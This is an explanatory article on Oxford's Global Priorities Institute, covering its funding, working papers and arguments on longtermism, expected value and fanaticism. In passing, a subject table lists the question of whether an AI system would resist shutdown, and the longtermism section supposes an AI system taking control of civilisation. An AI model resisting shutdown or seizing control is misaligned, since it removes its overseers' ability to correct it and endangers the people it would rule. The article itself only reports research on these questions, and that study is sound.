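# The Global Priorities Institute's working papers and newsletter, 2018–2025

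## The institute, its working papers and its newsletter

The Global Priorities Institute was a research institute at the University of Oxford that worked on philosophy, economics and psychology from 2018 until the end of July 2025. Its researchers studied how people with limited resources can do the most good, where a benefit counts the same no matter who gets it. Academics had written fairly little on many of the problems this raises, and the institute wanted both to research them and to get more academics to do so. It published about 110 working papers, plain-language summaries of some of them, and an email newsletter.

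Three ideas come up in nearly all of this work. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000 lives has an expected value of twenty lives, so someone who goes by expected value prefers it to saving ten lives for certain. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future largely determine which of our present options are best. The usual argument for longtermism uses the other two ideas. If a vast number of people may live after us, even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction has an enormous expected value. The main dispute in the institute's papers is whether this argument is sound.

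### History, money and closure

The Global Priorities Institute became a formal part of the university in January 2018, according to its *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved* (2018). A first research agenda had come out at the end of 2017. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was founding director from 2017 to 2022, according to the editors' biographies on Numilog's page for *Essays on Longtermism*. The institute sat within the Faculty of Philosophy and worked closely with the Department of Economics.

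The University of Oxford's launch notice, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, lists three donors. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured several core academic posts, including those of Greaves, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. The investor Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million for long-term stability. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave over £2 million and continued to fund the institute. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, publishes the same awards, for instance in *Global Priorities Institute* (2020). The two organisations published the following sums.

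| Date | Amount | Stated use | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 over five years, including a supplement from August 2019 | Three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors, seminars | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career research fellows | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 over four years | General support | Good Ventures |
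| August 2022 | $2,296,001 over two years | General support | Good Ventures |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operational costs | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 in two grants | Operational costs | Good Ventures |

These grants total about $17.6 million. The funder's rationale changed over time. It filed the 2018 grant under support for effective altruism (the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good), the 2021 grant under research on humanity's long-run future, and the later ones under global catastrophic risks. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the first grant for Open Philanthropy, later co-wrote one of the institute's working papers, and Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, co-wrote another. These ties are some reason to ask whether the money encouraged longtermist conclusions, though the series also published plenty of work by longtermism's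 critics, especially David Thorstad.

Greaves's successor was Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt said that the economists there had so far worked mostly on theory, and that she wanted more empirical research, a move into psychology, and a look at what the institute could add on AI. Her earlier research had led her to the problem of deciding under uncertainty. She had compiled estimates of the effects of bed nets, deworming and cash transfers, hoping to find the best intervention for a given outcome, and found that results varied widely from place to place. She reasoned that if effects are that hard to predict in a well-studied field, they must be even harder to predict where there is less evidence.

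The research agendas followed a similar course. The February 2019 agenda, introduced in *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019), made what it called the longtermism paradigm the main focus of the institute's own research for at least the next two years. The institute chose this focus because the idea seemed plausible, would change a lot if true, and had received little attention. General questions about how to choose between causes came second. In November 2024 the institute replaced this joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology, announced in *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (2024). The far future was now one of four sections in the philosophy agenda. The others covered minds and wellbeing (including those of animals and possible digital minds), the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and ethical prioritisation in general.

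On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of that announcement thought psychology an odd choice for understanding decisions about pandemics or nuclear weapons, since institutions and politics explain most of how such decisions turn out. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist at the institute, agreed that institutions matter but defended psychology as one angle among several. Another reader asked how a wider agenda fitted with an apparently shrinking budget, given that Open Philanthropy had published no new grant for a year. Vivalt replied on 1 December 2024 that funding was "not as free as it was previously", but that the institute had other funders and its grants covered years of future work, so the lack of a new grant did not show that its budget was shrinking. She said the wider agenda was mainly meant to guide researchers elsewhere. She described economics and psychology at the institute as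 "stubs", since most of the work it supported in those fields was done at other universities.

In the same comment Vivalt said that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at the institute, would be acting director. The institute closed eight months later. It gave no reason in its closing notice, and no public explanation seems to exist. Nothing on record connects its closure to that of the Future of Humanity Institute, a separate body in the same faculty, which closed on 16 April 2024 after the faculty decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts, as 404 Media reported in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Vivalt's remark about funding is weak evidence of a reason, because she was answering a question about the agenda and did not mention closing.

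### How the series worked

A working paper is a numbered draft of a research article that an institute publishes, often before a journal accepts it. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Working papers* series, the numbering restarted each year, so the 2021 version of Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism is No. 5-2021. The institute accepted drafts from its own researchers and from outsiders if the topic was central to its agenda. A separate, much smaller set of technical reports covered topics such as the number of people who may ever live and the cost-effectiveness of looking for asteroids.

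In the early years, at least, many ideas for papers began in working groups. Researchers met to brainstorm a topic from the agenda, drew up a ranked list of possible articles, and then wrote the most promising ones. The groups of 2018 took on longtermism, risk aversion, tiny probabilities of huge payoffs, the indirect effects of charity, repeated changes of moral view, coordination between donors, and long-run economic growth. Several of these became the series' main themes. Not everything from that year lasted: of the ten papers that the institute described in November 2018, only about four turn up in the numbered series. (One of the missing ones was a study of hand-powered water pumps in rural Tanzania, a long way from the far future.)

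Authors revised papers after posting them, sometimes heavily, so two citations of the same title may refer to different versions. "Existential risk and growth" first listed Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, as its only author; a later version added Philip Trammell of the institute as first author. Thorstad's "Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" had dropped "Three" from its title by the time the journal *Ethics* published it in 2024. The strong longtermism paper did not appear in its final form, as a book chapter, until 2025. Some papers, such as Mogensen's "Staking our future" (2019), were still working papers when the institute closed.

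The Global Priorities Institute's complete list, *All GPI working papers*, has 111 entries. Two papers appear in two versions each, so the list has 109 distinct papers. The table below sorts the entries by the subject headings that the institute used on its closing page. A handful of entries have no heading there, so the table places them under the subjects their titles suggest.

| Subject | Entries | Share | Typical questions |
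|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism, existential risk and population ethics | 33 | 30% | Does the far future outweigh the present? Is there a reason to create happy people? |
| Economics | 26 | 23% | How should governments discount future benefits? Does growth raise or lower the risk of catastrophe? |
| Decision theory and moral uncertainty | 24 | 22% | Should a tiny chance of a vast good settle a choice? |
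| Risks from AI | 7 | 6% | Would an AI system resist shutdown? |
| Political philosophy | 6 | 5% | How could institutions take account of future people? |
| Psychology | 6 | 5% | How bad do people think human extinction would be? |
| Digital minds | 5 | 5% | Could an AI system be conscious? |
| Mind and value | 4 | 4% | Can a being without feelings fare well or badly? |

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. About ten of the 33 papers in the top row are on it, and two more come under economics. Philosophy as a whole makes up just over 70 per cent of the list, which fits what the institute admitted in 2018: philosophers had founded it, and the economics side was harder to build.

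Most of the institute's philosophy papers on AI risk and digital minds came late. The list runs roughly from newest to oldest, and ten of the twelve are among its first 38 entries. (Three economics papers also deal with AI.) So the institute's philosophers had been writing about AI for a while by the time the 2024 agenda gave it its own section. Vivalt likewise said that the agenda reflected hires the institute had already made.

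Roughly two entries in five list no author with a post at the institute, though "et al." replaces a few names. Outside authors ranged from graduate students to established economists such as Charles Jones of Stanford. Among the institute's own authors, Mogensen stands out, with his name on 19 entries.

### Summaries, newsletter and events

Most of the papers are difficult for readers outside the field, and some are difficult even for specialists. The Global Priorities Institute put summaries of 18 of them, all philosophy papers, on its website. These include the four papers at the centre of the dispute over longtermism: Greaves and MacAskill's case for it, Christian Tarsney's test of that case, Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism (the view that for any guaranteed good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better), and Thorstad's "High risk, low reward". The summaries outline the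 arguments, but readers will need the papers for the models and qualifications.

The email newsletter was for people who wanted to follow the institute without checking its website, and the site still takes sign-ups for news of any future projects that continue its mission. Much of the institute's news also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The November 2018 update contained a progress report, notices of lectures and scholarships, an advertisement for a head of research operations, an account of the working groups and the abstracts of ten papers. It was meant for academics who might want to collaborate and members of the effective altruism movement who might want to apply for something. Shorter notices appeared in *EA Organization Updates* (2025), a monthly round-up of news submitted by organisations. The May 2025 round-up included an invitation to the public to attend the institute's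 last memorial lectures.

Those lectures came in two series, one in philosophy named after Derek Parfit, whose work shaped modern population ethics, and one in economics named after Tony Atkinson, who studied inequality. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave the first Atkinson lecture in 2018, and the philosopher Orri Stefánsson asked in the 2021 Parfit lecture whether equality of welfare should be a global priority, according to OxTalks, Oxford's events listing. The institute also held 20 academic workshops, offered scholarships and prizes to doctoral students at Oxford, and brought early-career researchers to Oxford in the summer, at first as visitors and later through the Global Priorities Fellowship. It did not run the fellowship in 2024. Vivalt attributed this to the researchers' time it took and to a judgement that most of the benefit came from a few top participants, so running it less often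 and more selectively would lose little. A predoctoral programme in economics prepared graduates for doctoral study, and the institute counted 14 placements from it at universities including Stanford, Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics (LSE).

### Influence, and what came after

The clearest evidence that other academics took the work seriously is that some of the most selective journals in philosophy published it. *Ethics* published Wilkinson's paper on fanaticism and Thorstad's on moral mathematics, and *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published "High risk, low reward". *The Journal of Philosophy* published two papers from the series and *Noûs* at least three. Versions of the economics papers appeared in journals of similar standing, including *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *American Economic Review*. These are weaker evidence about the institute,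 because Maya Eden, Bård Harstad and Jones, who wrote them, worked at other universities and could very likely have published in those journals without it.

The evidence that the institute influenced decisions is much weaker. It set out in 2018 to inform policymakers and philanthropists, and its researchers contributed a document to a United Nations consultation on governing AI. But in its account of its seven years, the institute lists papers, workshops and placements, and names no government or foundation that changed a decision because of them. This is perhaps not surprising for foundational research over so short a period.

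The institute's last large product was *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access book edited by Greaves, Thorstad and Jacob Barrett, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. It contains the final version of the case for strong longtermism. Several other chapters began as working papers, including Tarsney and Wilkinson's on longtermism in an infinite world and Shulman and Elliott Thornley's on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes. That autumn, the Effective Altruism Forum ran an essay competition on the book, with a first prize of $1,000 (*EA Organization Updates*, September 2025).

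The researchers now work at several institutions. Greaves is still a professor at Oxford, Thorstad and Barrett are at Vanderbilt University, and Tarsney is at the University of Toronto. MacAskill publishes with Forethought, a research organisation. Days after the institute closed, he published a series of essays there, *Better Futures* (2025), arguing that improving the quality of the future matters as much as making sure humanity survives.

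The nearest thing to a successor is the Global Priorities Research Group, which LSE announced in 2026 under Mogensen, whom the University of Oxford had listed as the institute's assistant director. The group has a similar mission but covers only philosophy, and it is starting small. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertised two postdoctoral posts, each funded for four years. The workshops on global priorities research have also continued. Oxford held the sixteenth in its series in June 2026, according to PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, and LSE scheduled a first London workshop for December, with Greaves and Tarsney among the speakers listed in PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*.

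## The case for strong longtermism and Tarsney's test of it

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves (the institute's founding director) and MacAskill, is the institute's main argument for longtermism. It defends two claims. Axiological strong longtermism is the view that far-future effects are the most important determinant of how good our options are. Deontic strong longtermism is the view that they are the most important determinant of what we ought to do. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, since most people think morality sometimes allows or even requires us to pass up the best outcome, as when a surgeon could kill one patient to save five.

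### What the thesis covers

Greaves and MacAskill apply the claim about value to the most important decisions people face today, in which a society or a philanthropist decides how to spend money that could go to any cause, or a person chooses a career. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts about 100 years from now. "Good" means good given what we know when we decide, so a plan that fails through bad luck may still have been the best one.

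To reach that conclusion, they need to show that the most good anyone can do for the far future, without harming the near future on balance, is many times the most good anyone can do for the near future. Suppose the figures are 1,000 and 1. Any option within 10 per cent of the best is then worth at least 900 in total. At most 1 of that can come from the near future, so at least 899 comes from the far future.

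The 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* applied the thesis to "a wide class of decision situations". Its main example was Shivani, an imaginary philanthropist with $10,000 to spend on whatever would most improve the world, and they assumed that at least 10¹⁵ people were still to come. In 2021 they narrowed the class of decisions and raised their main population estimate to 10²⁴, a billion times higher. The Global Priorities Institute (2021) also listed new sections on cluelessness and fanaticism, and more detail on how to reduce existential risk. The final version, in the 2025 book, still defends both claims.

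### How much good $100 can do

The argument's two premises are that the expected number of future people is vast and that we can predictably make their future better. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number using several scenarios. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with 10 billion people per century, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Settling the Solar System would bring the number to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. Conscious digital minds could raise it to 10⁴⁵. The largest scenarios dominate the expected number even for someone who thinks them very unlikely. A 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way alone adds 10³² people. This is why they think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. But they don't want the whole case to depend on tiny probabilities for speculative scenarios, so they repeat their calculations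 with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the second of which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

A natural objection to the second premise is that the effects of our actions fade or cancel out over time. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world persist once we enter them. Extinction is the clearest case, and they think survival is also fairly persistent. If we can shift the odds between two persistent states of very different value, the effect lasts.

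Their pandemic example starts from estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century and got results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill take the geometric mean of the two lower estimates, about 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%, or about 1 in 2.2 million, as Thornley's *Summary* of the paper puts it. With 10²⁴ future people, that saves about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ lives in expectation, or about 180 million per $100, which they round to 200 million. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that malaria bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

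With 10¹⁴ people, the same $250 billion saves about 45 million lives, or 0.018 per $100 (they round it to 0.02). At that population, bednets save slightly more lives per dollar. The table gives the results for all their examples.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey of asteroids (largely complete by 2012) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
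| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparation | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making artificial superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that pandemic preparation and further asteroid detection fall short at 10¹⁴ future lives, but they think the thesis still holds there because of work on AI risk. The AI estimate has the least evidence behind it. Expert surveys put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1 to 10 per cent, and Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume 0.1 per cent. They then judge that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 per cent of these catastrophes, which is essentially a guess. They made it in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent less than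 $30 million a year on it, and they say this neglect is crucial to their argument. A reader who rules out space settlement and digital minds therefore has to rest the case for strong longtermism on that guess.

If none of these projects is good enough, they argue, a society could pay for research into better ones or invest the money until one turns up. To refute the thesis on grounds of intractability, a critic would have to show that nothing we can do now matters much to the far future and that nobody is likely to find anything that does. This makes the thesis harder to refute but less informative about what to fund.

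The argument also depends on a zero rate of pure time preference, meaning that a benefit doesn't count for less just because it comes later. If well-being lost 1 per cent of its weight every year, only about 37 per cent of the total weight of an endless, steady future would come after the next 100 years. Nearly all moral philosophers accept the zero rate, but economists are more divided.

### Cluelessness, and views on which extinction is no loss

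One objection is that we are clueless about the far future, in that we can't tell, even in expectation, whether a given action will make it better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish several versions of this worry. One is that even a shopping trip changes who will be born centuries from now, with enormous and unforeseeable results. They reply that such effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, whereas work on AI safety is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

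A harder version of the problem concerns considerations nobody has thought of. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering the value of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can include a catch-all possibility for whatever we have missed, and that acting on our best assessment of the rest is still rational. That is enough for their thesis, which is about value given the available information, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether the money will help.

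Other critics think the probabilities are too arbitrary to rely on, or that we should use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Greaves and MacAskill say the AI example would fail if there were 10¹⁴ future people and a 0.001 per cent risk of catastrophe, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk. Spending on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious, and they are less sure that a reasonable range of probabilities would exclude it. They consider it irrational simply to prefer known odds to unknown ones. They add that humanity already faces very uncertain risks, and that preparing for pandemics needn't increase the overall uncertainty.

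Person-affecting views raise a different problem. On these views an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and extinction leaves no future people for whom it could be worse. Greaves and MacAskill's answer again relies on superintelligence. An AI system that took control, or a dictator who used one to entrench his rule, might still preside over a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. Guiding AI would then improve the lives of people who will exist in any case, instead of adding more people. The same answer works for those who expect the future to be bad on balance, since they too should want it to be less bad. It doesn't work for "narrow" person-affecting views, on which outcomes that contain different people can't be compared. Greaves and MacAskill reject such views as implausible for that reason.

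### From value to duty

Greaves and MacAskill get from value to duty with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, doing so requires fairly little sacrifice, and it breaks no serious moral constraint, such as the ban on killing innocent people. The most important decisions today meet these conditions. For example, donating to pandemic prevention instead of bednets violates nobody's rights and costs the donor nothing extra. By the claim about value, the near-best options in these decisions are the ones that do most for the far future, so we ought to choose one of them.

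In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the 2019 version of this step using a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under electrical equipment in a television station and is getting painful shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers are watching, even though the total enjoyment at stake grows without limit as the audience grows.

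Mogensen uses a sequence of choices to argue that freeing Jones, though it is our duty, is not the better outcome if enough viewers are affected. It is better to relieve slightly milder pain in many more people than to relieve Jones's pain. It is better still to relieve even milder pain in even more people, and so on down to annoyance at a missed match. If each step is an improvement, then sparing enough viewers is better than freeing Jones. We can't combine a series of duties in the same way. We ought to divert a train from five people even if it kills one person elsewhere. We ought to let the five die rather than push that person into the train's path and leave her with a life barely worth living. Yet if the only choice is between killing her with the train and pushing her so that she survives, badly injured, it is false that we ought to kill her.

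The 2021 premise has more conditions than the one Mogensen attacked, but Jones's case seems to meet them all. Leaving him there would require no sacrifice from the rescuer and would break no constraint of the usual kind. The case also resembles longtermist giving in that a donation to AI safety offers each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit, and someone who thinks small claims never add up to a large one may prefer to help people in serious need now. (Bednets also only lower each child's chance of dying, but by much more.) Heikkinen (2022) takes this line in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, disputing that the thesis fits plausible non-consequentialist theories. Emma Curran, whose work PhilPapers lists under partial aggregation (the view that only sufficiently similar claims add up), argues that reducing extinction risk gives future people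 very weak claims on our help, whether we look at their chances beforehand or at how things turn out.

Greaves and MacAskill think this argument proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any particular person, and so can a voter, but we think at least some people in such positions have a duty to act. In a footnote, they report a referee's reply that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. They don't answer this reply, which seems to me the crux.

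Mogensen's other objection uses the non-identity problem. Almost anything we do to change the far future also changes which people will live in it. If we guide AI badly, the people who live in the worse future can't complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed in the better one. Southan (2022) explains in a summary of the paper that Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid disputes about adding people by appealing to the average well-being of a population of roughly fixed size. Mogensen's objection applies to this version of the case. He describes a view on which the better future is better by an astronomical amount, but we have no duty to put it first. He presents this view only as plausible and in need of further scrutiny. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, and that governments clearly ought to act on climate change.

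### How many decisions it covers

Thorstad's first objection to longtermism in the series, in *The scope of longtermism* (2021), was about its reach. He accepts that the long-term benefits of an option sometimes "swamp" the short-term effects of every alternative. His example is the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for large asteroids near Earth. He puts its cost at about $7 per expected future life if only 10¹³ people are still to come. But his stated inputs (one impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that an impact would cause extinction, and a $70 million bill) give about $42,000. The $7 figure seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact this century. With 10¹⁸ people the cost is about 40 cents, so the example still works, but it needs a much larger future population than he thought.

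Thorstad argues that such cases are rare. As effects get larger, their probability usually falls faster than their value rises, and most effects don't last. Economists who compared the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century later found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects may have lasted, such as the damage the African slave trade did to social trust, but most of these were also enormous at the time. Where effects do last, we often can't tell whether they are good or bad. It's still hard to say, for example, whether the Roman destruction of Carthage was good for the world. Thorstad adds that people are often unaware of the options that would do the most for the far future.

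None of this refutes the 2021 thesis, which covers only the most important decisions. Thorstad deliberately targeted the broader 2019 wording. Greaves later took up the question with Tarsney in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They distinguish the minimal form that the standard arguments support from a more far-reaching one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

### Tarsney's test

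Greaves and MacAskill represent every danger after this century with one number, the expected size of the future. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models those later dangers explicitly. He worries that our ability to predict the effects of our actions may shrink faster than the future grows. Political experts often forecast little better than chance, forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and there are few historical examples of anyone successfully predicting the effects of their actions centuries later.

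Tarsney imagines a foundation with $1 million to spend. It could spend the money on public health in poor countries, which would buy 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), an amount he calls one valon. Or it could try to reduce existential risk, say by funding research on dangerous pathogens. In his model, this has value only if it helps humanity survive the next 1,000 years, and only until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether we survived those years. For example, a later war or plague might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve and take its place.

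If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e⁻ʳᵗ, so r works like a discount rate. In the cubic growth model, humanity spreads through space, and the value of the grant is:

EV(L) = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ · n(s(t − tₗ))] · e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Here p is the amount by which the grant raises the probability of surviving the first 1,000 years, and t counts the years after that. The value of civilisation per year is vₑ on Earth and vₛ for each settled star. Settlement begins at time tₗ and moves outwards at speed s. The number of stars within distance x of Earth is n(x), and T is the time when the last stars burn out. The value of the grant depends strongly on r because n(x) grows with the cube of x. While settlement stays inside the Milky Way, the part of the integral due to space settlement is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r makes the grant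 about sixteen times as valuable.

The steady state model keeps humanity on Earth at a constant population until the Sun makes the planet too hot, about 500 million years from now:

EV(L) = p × ∫₀ᵀ vₑ · e⁻ʳᵗ dt ≈ p · vₑ / r

Here halving r only doubles the value of the grant.

Tarsney chooses most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. For p, he supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for 1,000 years, could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, which gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that the average star supports only 300 million people, and he keeps r constant, although many people expect existential risk to fall after the present century or so (the time of perils hypothesis). But he favours longtermism by assuming that the grant is certain to help at least a little on average, so the model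 doesn't test the worry that we can't tell whether such a grant would do good or harm.

With space settlement, the existential risk grant beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. Without settlement, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Still without settlement, at one event per million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, the grant is worth about a hundredth as much as public health. Much of this gap comes from Tarsney's cautiously low value for p. Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures imply a p about ninety times higher, which makes the two grants worth roughly the same, much as bednets and pandemic preparation were with 10¹⁴ future people.

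The calculation so far treats r as known. Suppose instead that someone is 99.9 per cent sure that r is too high for the grant to matter, but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that r is 0.00001 and humanity settles space. The cubic growth formula values the grant at about 33,000 valons in that case, so the 0.1 per cent chance is worth 33 valons, easily more than public health. More extreme possibilities matter even more. Nick Bostrom has estimated that the energy of an average star could support simulated minds equivalent to 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. If we give that a one-in-a-million chance, the grant is worth over 100 valons even when r is as high as 1 per cent a year.

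Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends mostly on those tiny probabilities. It may then need either empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious, or a willingness to base decisions on minuscule probabilities.

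## Tiny probabilities of enormous value: the papers on fanaticism

The fullest defence of choosing a tiny chance of enormous value over a certain but modest good is Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). It opens with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager, in which a donor can spend $2,000 either on malaria bednets, which would certainly prevent one death, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, there is a tiny chance that funding the research would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. This idea goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better option, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

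The argument doesn't depend on infinite value. Wilkinson defines fanaticism using only finite amounts:

For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that an ε chance of V, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

Expected value theory (the view that the option with the highest expected value is best) implies fanaticism, because V can always be larger than v/ε. But rejecting expected value theory is not enough to avoid fanaticism. Imagine someone who values saving lives by the square root of the number saved, so that saving four lives counts only twice as much as saving one. They would choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving many lives over saving one for certain only if more than a trillion lives were at stake. Under expected value theory, anything over a million would be enough. This person is very averse to risk but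 still fanatical, since some number of lives is always enough.

Most people find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. These studies only help Wilkinson a little, because someone can agree that it's foolish to ignore a 1 per cent chance and still think it sensible to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

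The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works only over many repetitions, and we only live once. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices, so long shots eventually succeed if enough people take them. For a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, that would require far more people than will ever live on Earth, though Wilkinson thinks the universe may well contain infinitely many decision-makers. He admits that the reply isn't decisive.

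### The chain of trades

Wilkinson's simplest argument comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas retell it in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) as a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its probability by a tenth of a per cent.

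| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Wilkinson's version uses lives saved and has two premises. The first is transitivity, meaning that an option is better than anything that is worse than some option it beats. The second, Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some small proportional cut in probability for which a large enough increase in the payoff always compensates. Wilkinson concedes that a critic could find denying Minimal Trade-Offs less strange than accepting fanaticism.

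Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be reckless (their word for fanatical), timid or non-transitive. A timid theory sometimes permits passing up any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. If the first is better than the last, every ticket is worse than some other ticket, so none is best. They leave non-transitivity to the large literature on it and concentrate on the drawbacks of timidity and recklessness.

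In a blog post responding to the paradox, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This may be the right approach to the case of the devil, but it gives little guidance to a donor choosing between bednets and a project with a tiny chance of doing enormous good.

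### What it costs to refuse

Suppose someone would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of some vast good, but wouldn't give up saving 1,000 lives for the same chance of any good, however large. Multiplying every payoff in the first choice by 1,000 then changes the person's answer, even though the structure of the choice stays the same. This violates what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence. Theories that put an upper limit on utility violate it too, which Wilkinson finds hard to accept if the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first.

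The person could keep Scale Independence by holding that a one-in-a-million chance of any payoff is never better than a certain good, however trivial. Transitivity and stochastic dominance then imply that somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no payoff at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial payoff at the higher one. Stochastic dominance is the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level.

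Theories that ignore small probabilities have this problem. Beckstead and Thomas find tail discounting the most defensible version. It disregards the most extreme outcomes at either end except to break ties. It implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Tail discounting also permits long shots nearly as bad as those it rules out. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff is still better than any sure thing.

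An upper limit on value has odd results even when no probability is small. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit. A coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and an hour of misery is then better than one between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery. The limit also makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies.

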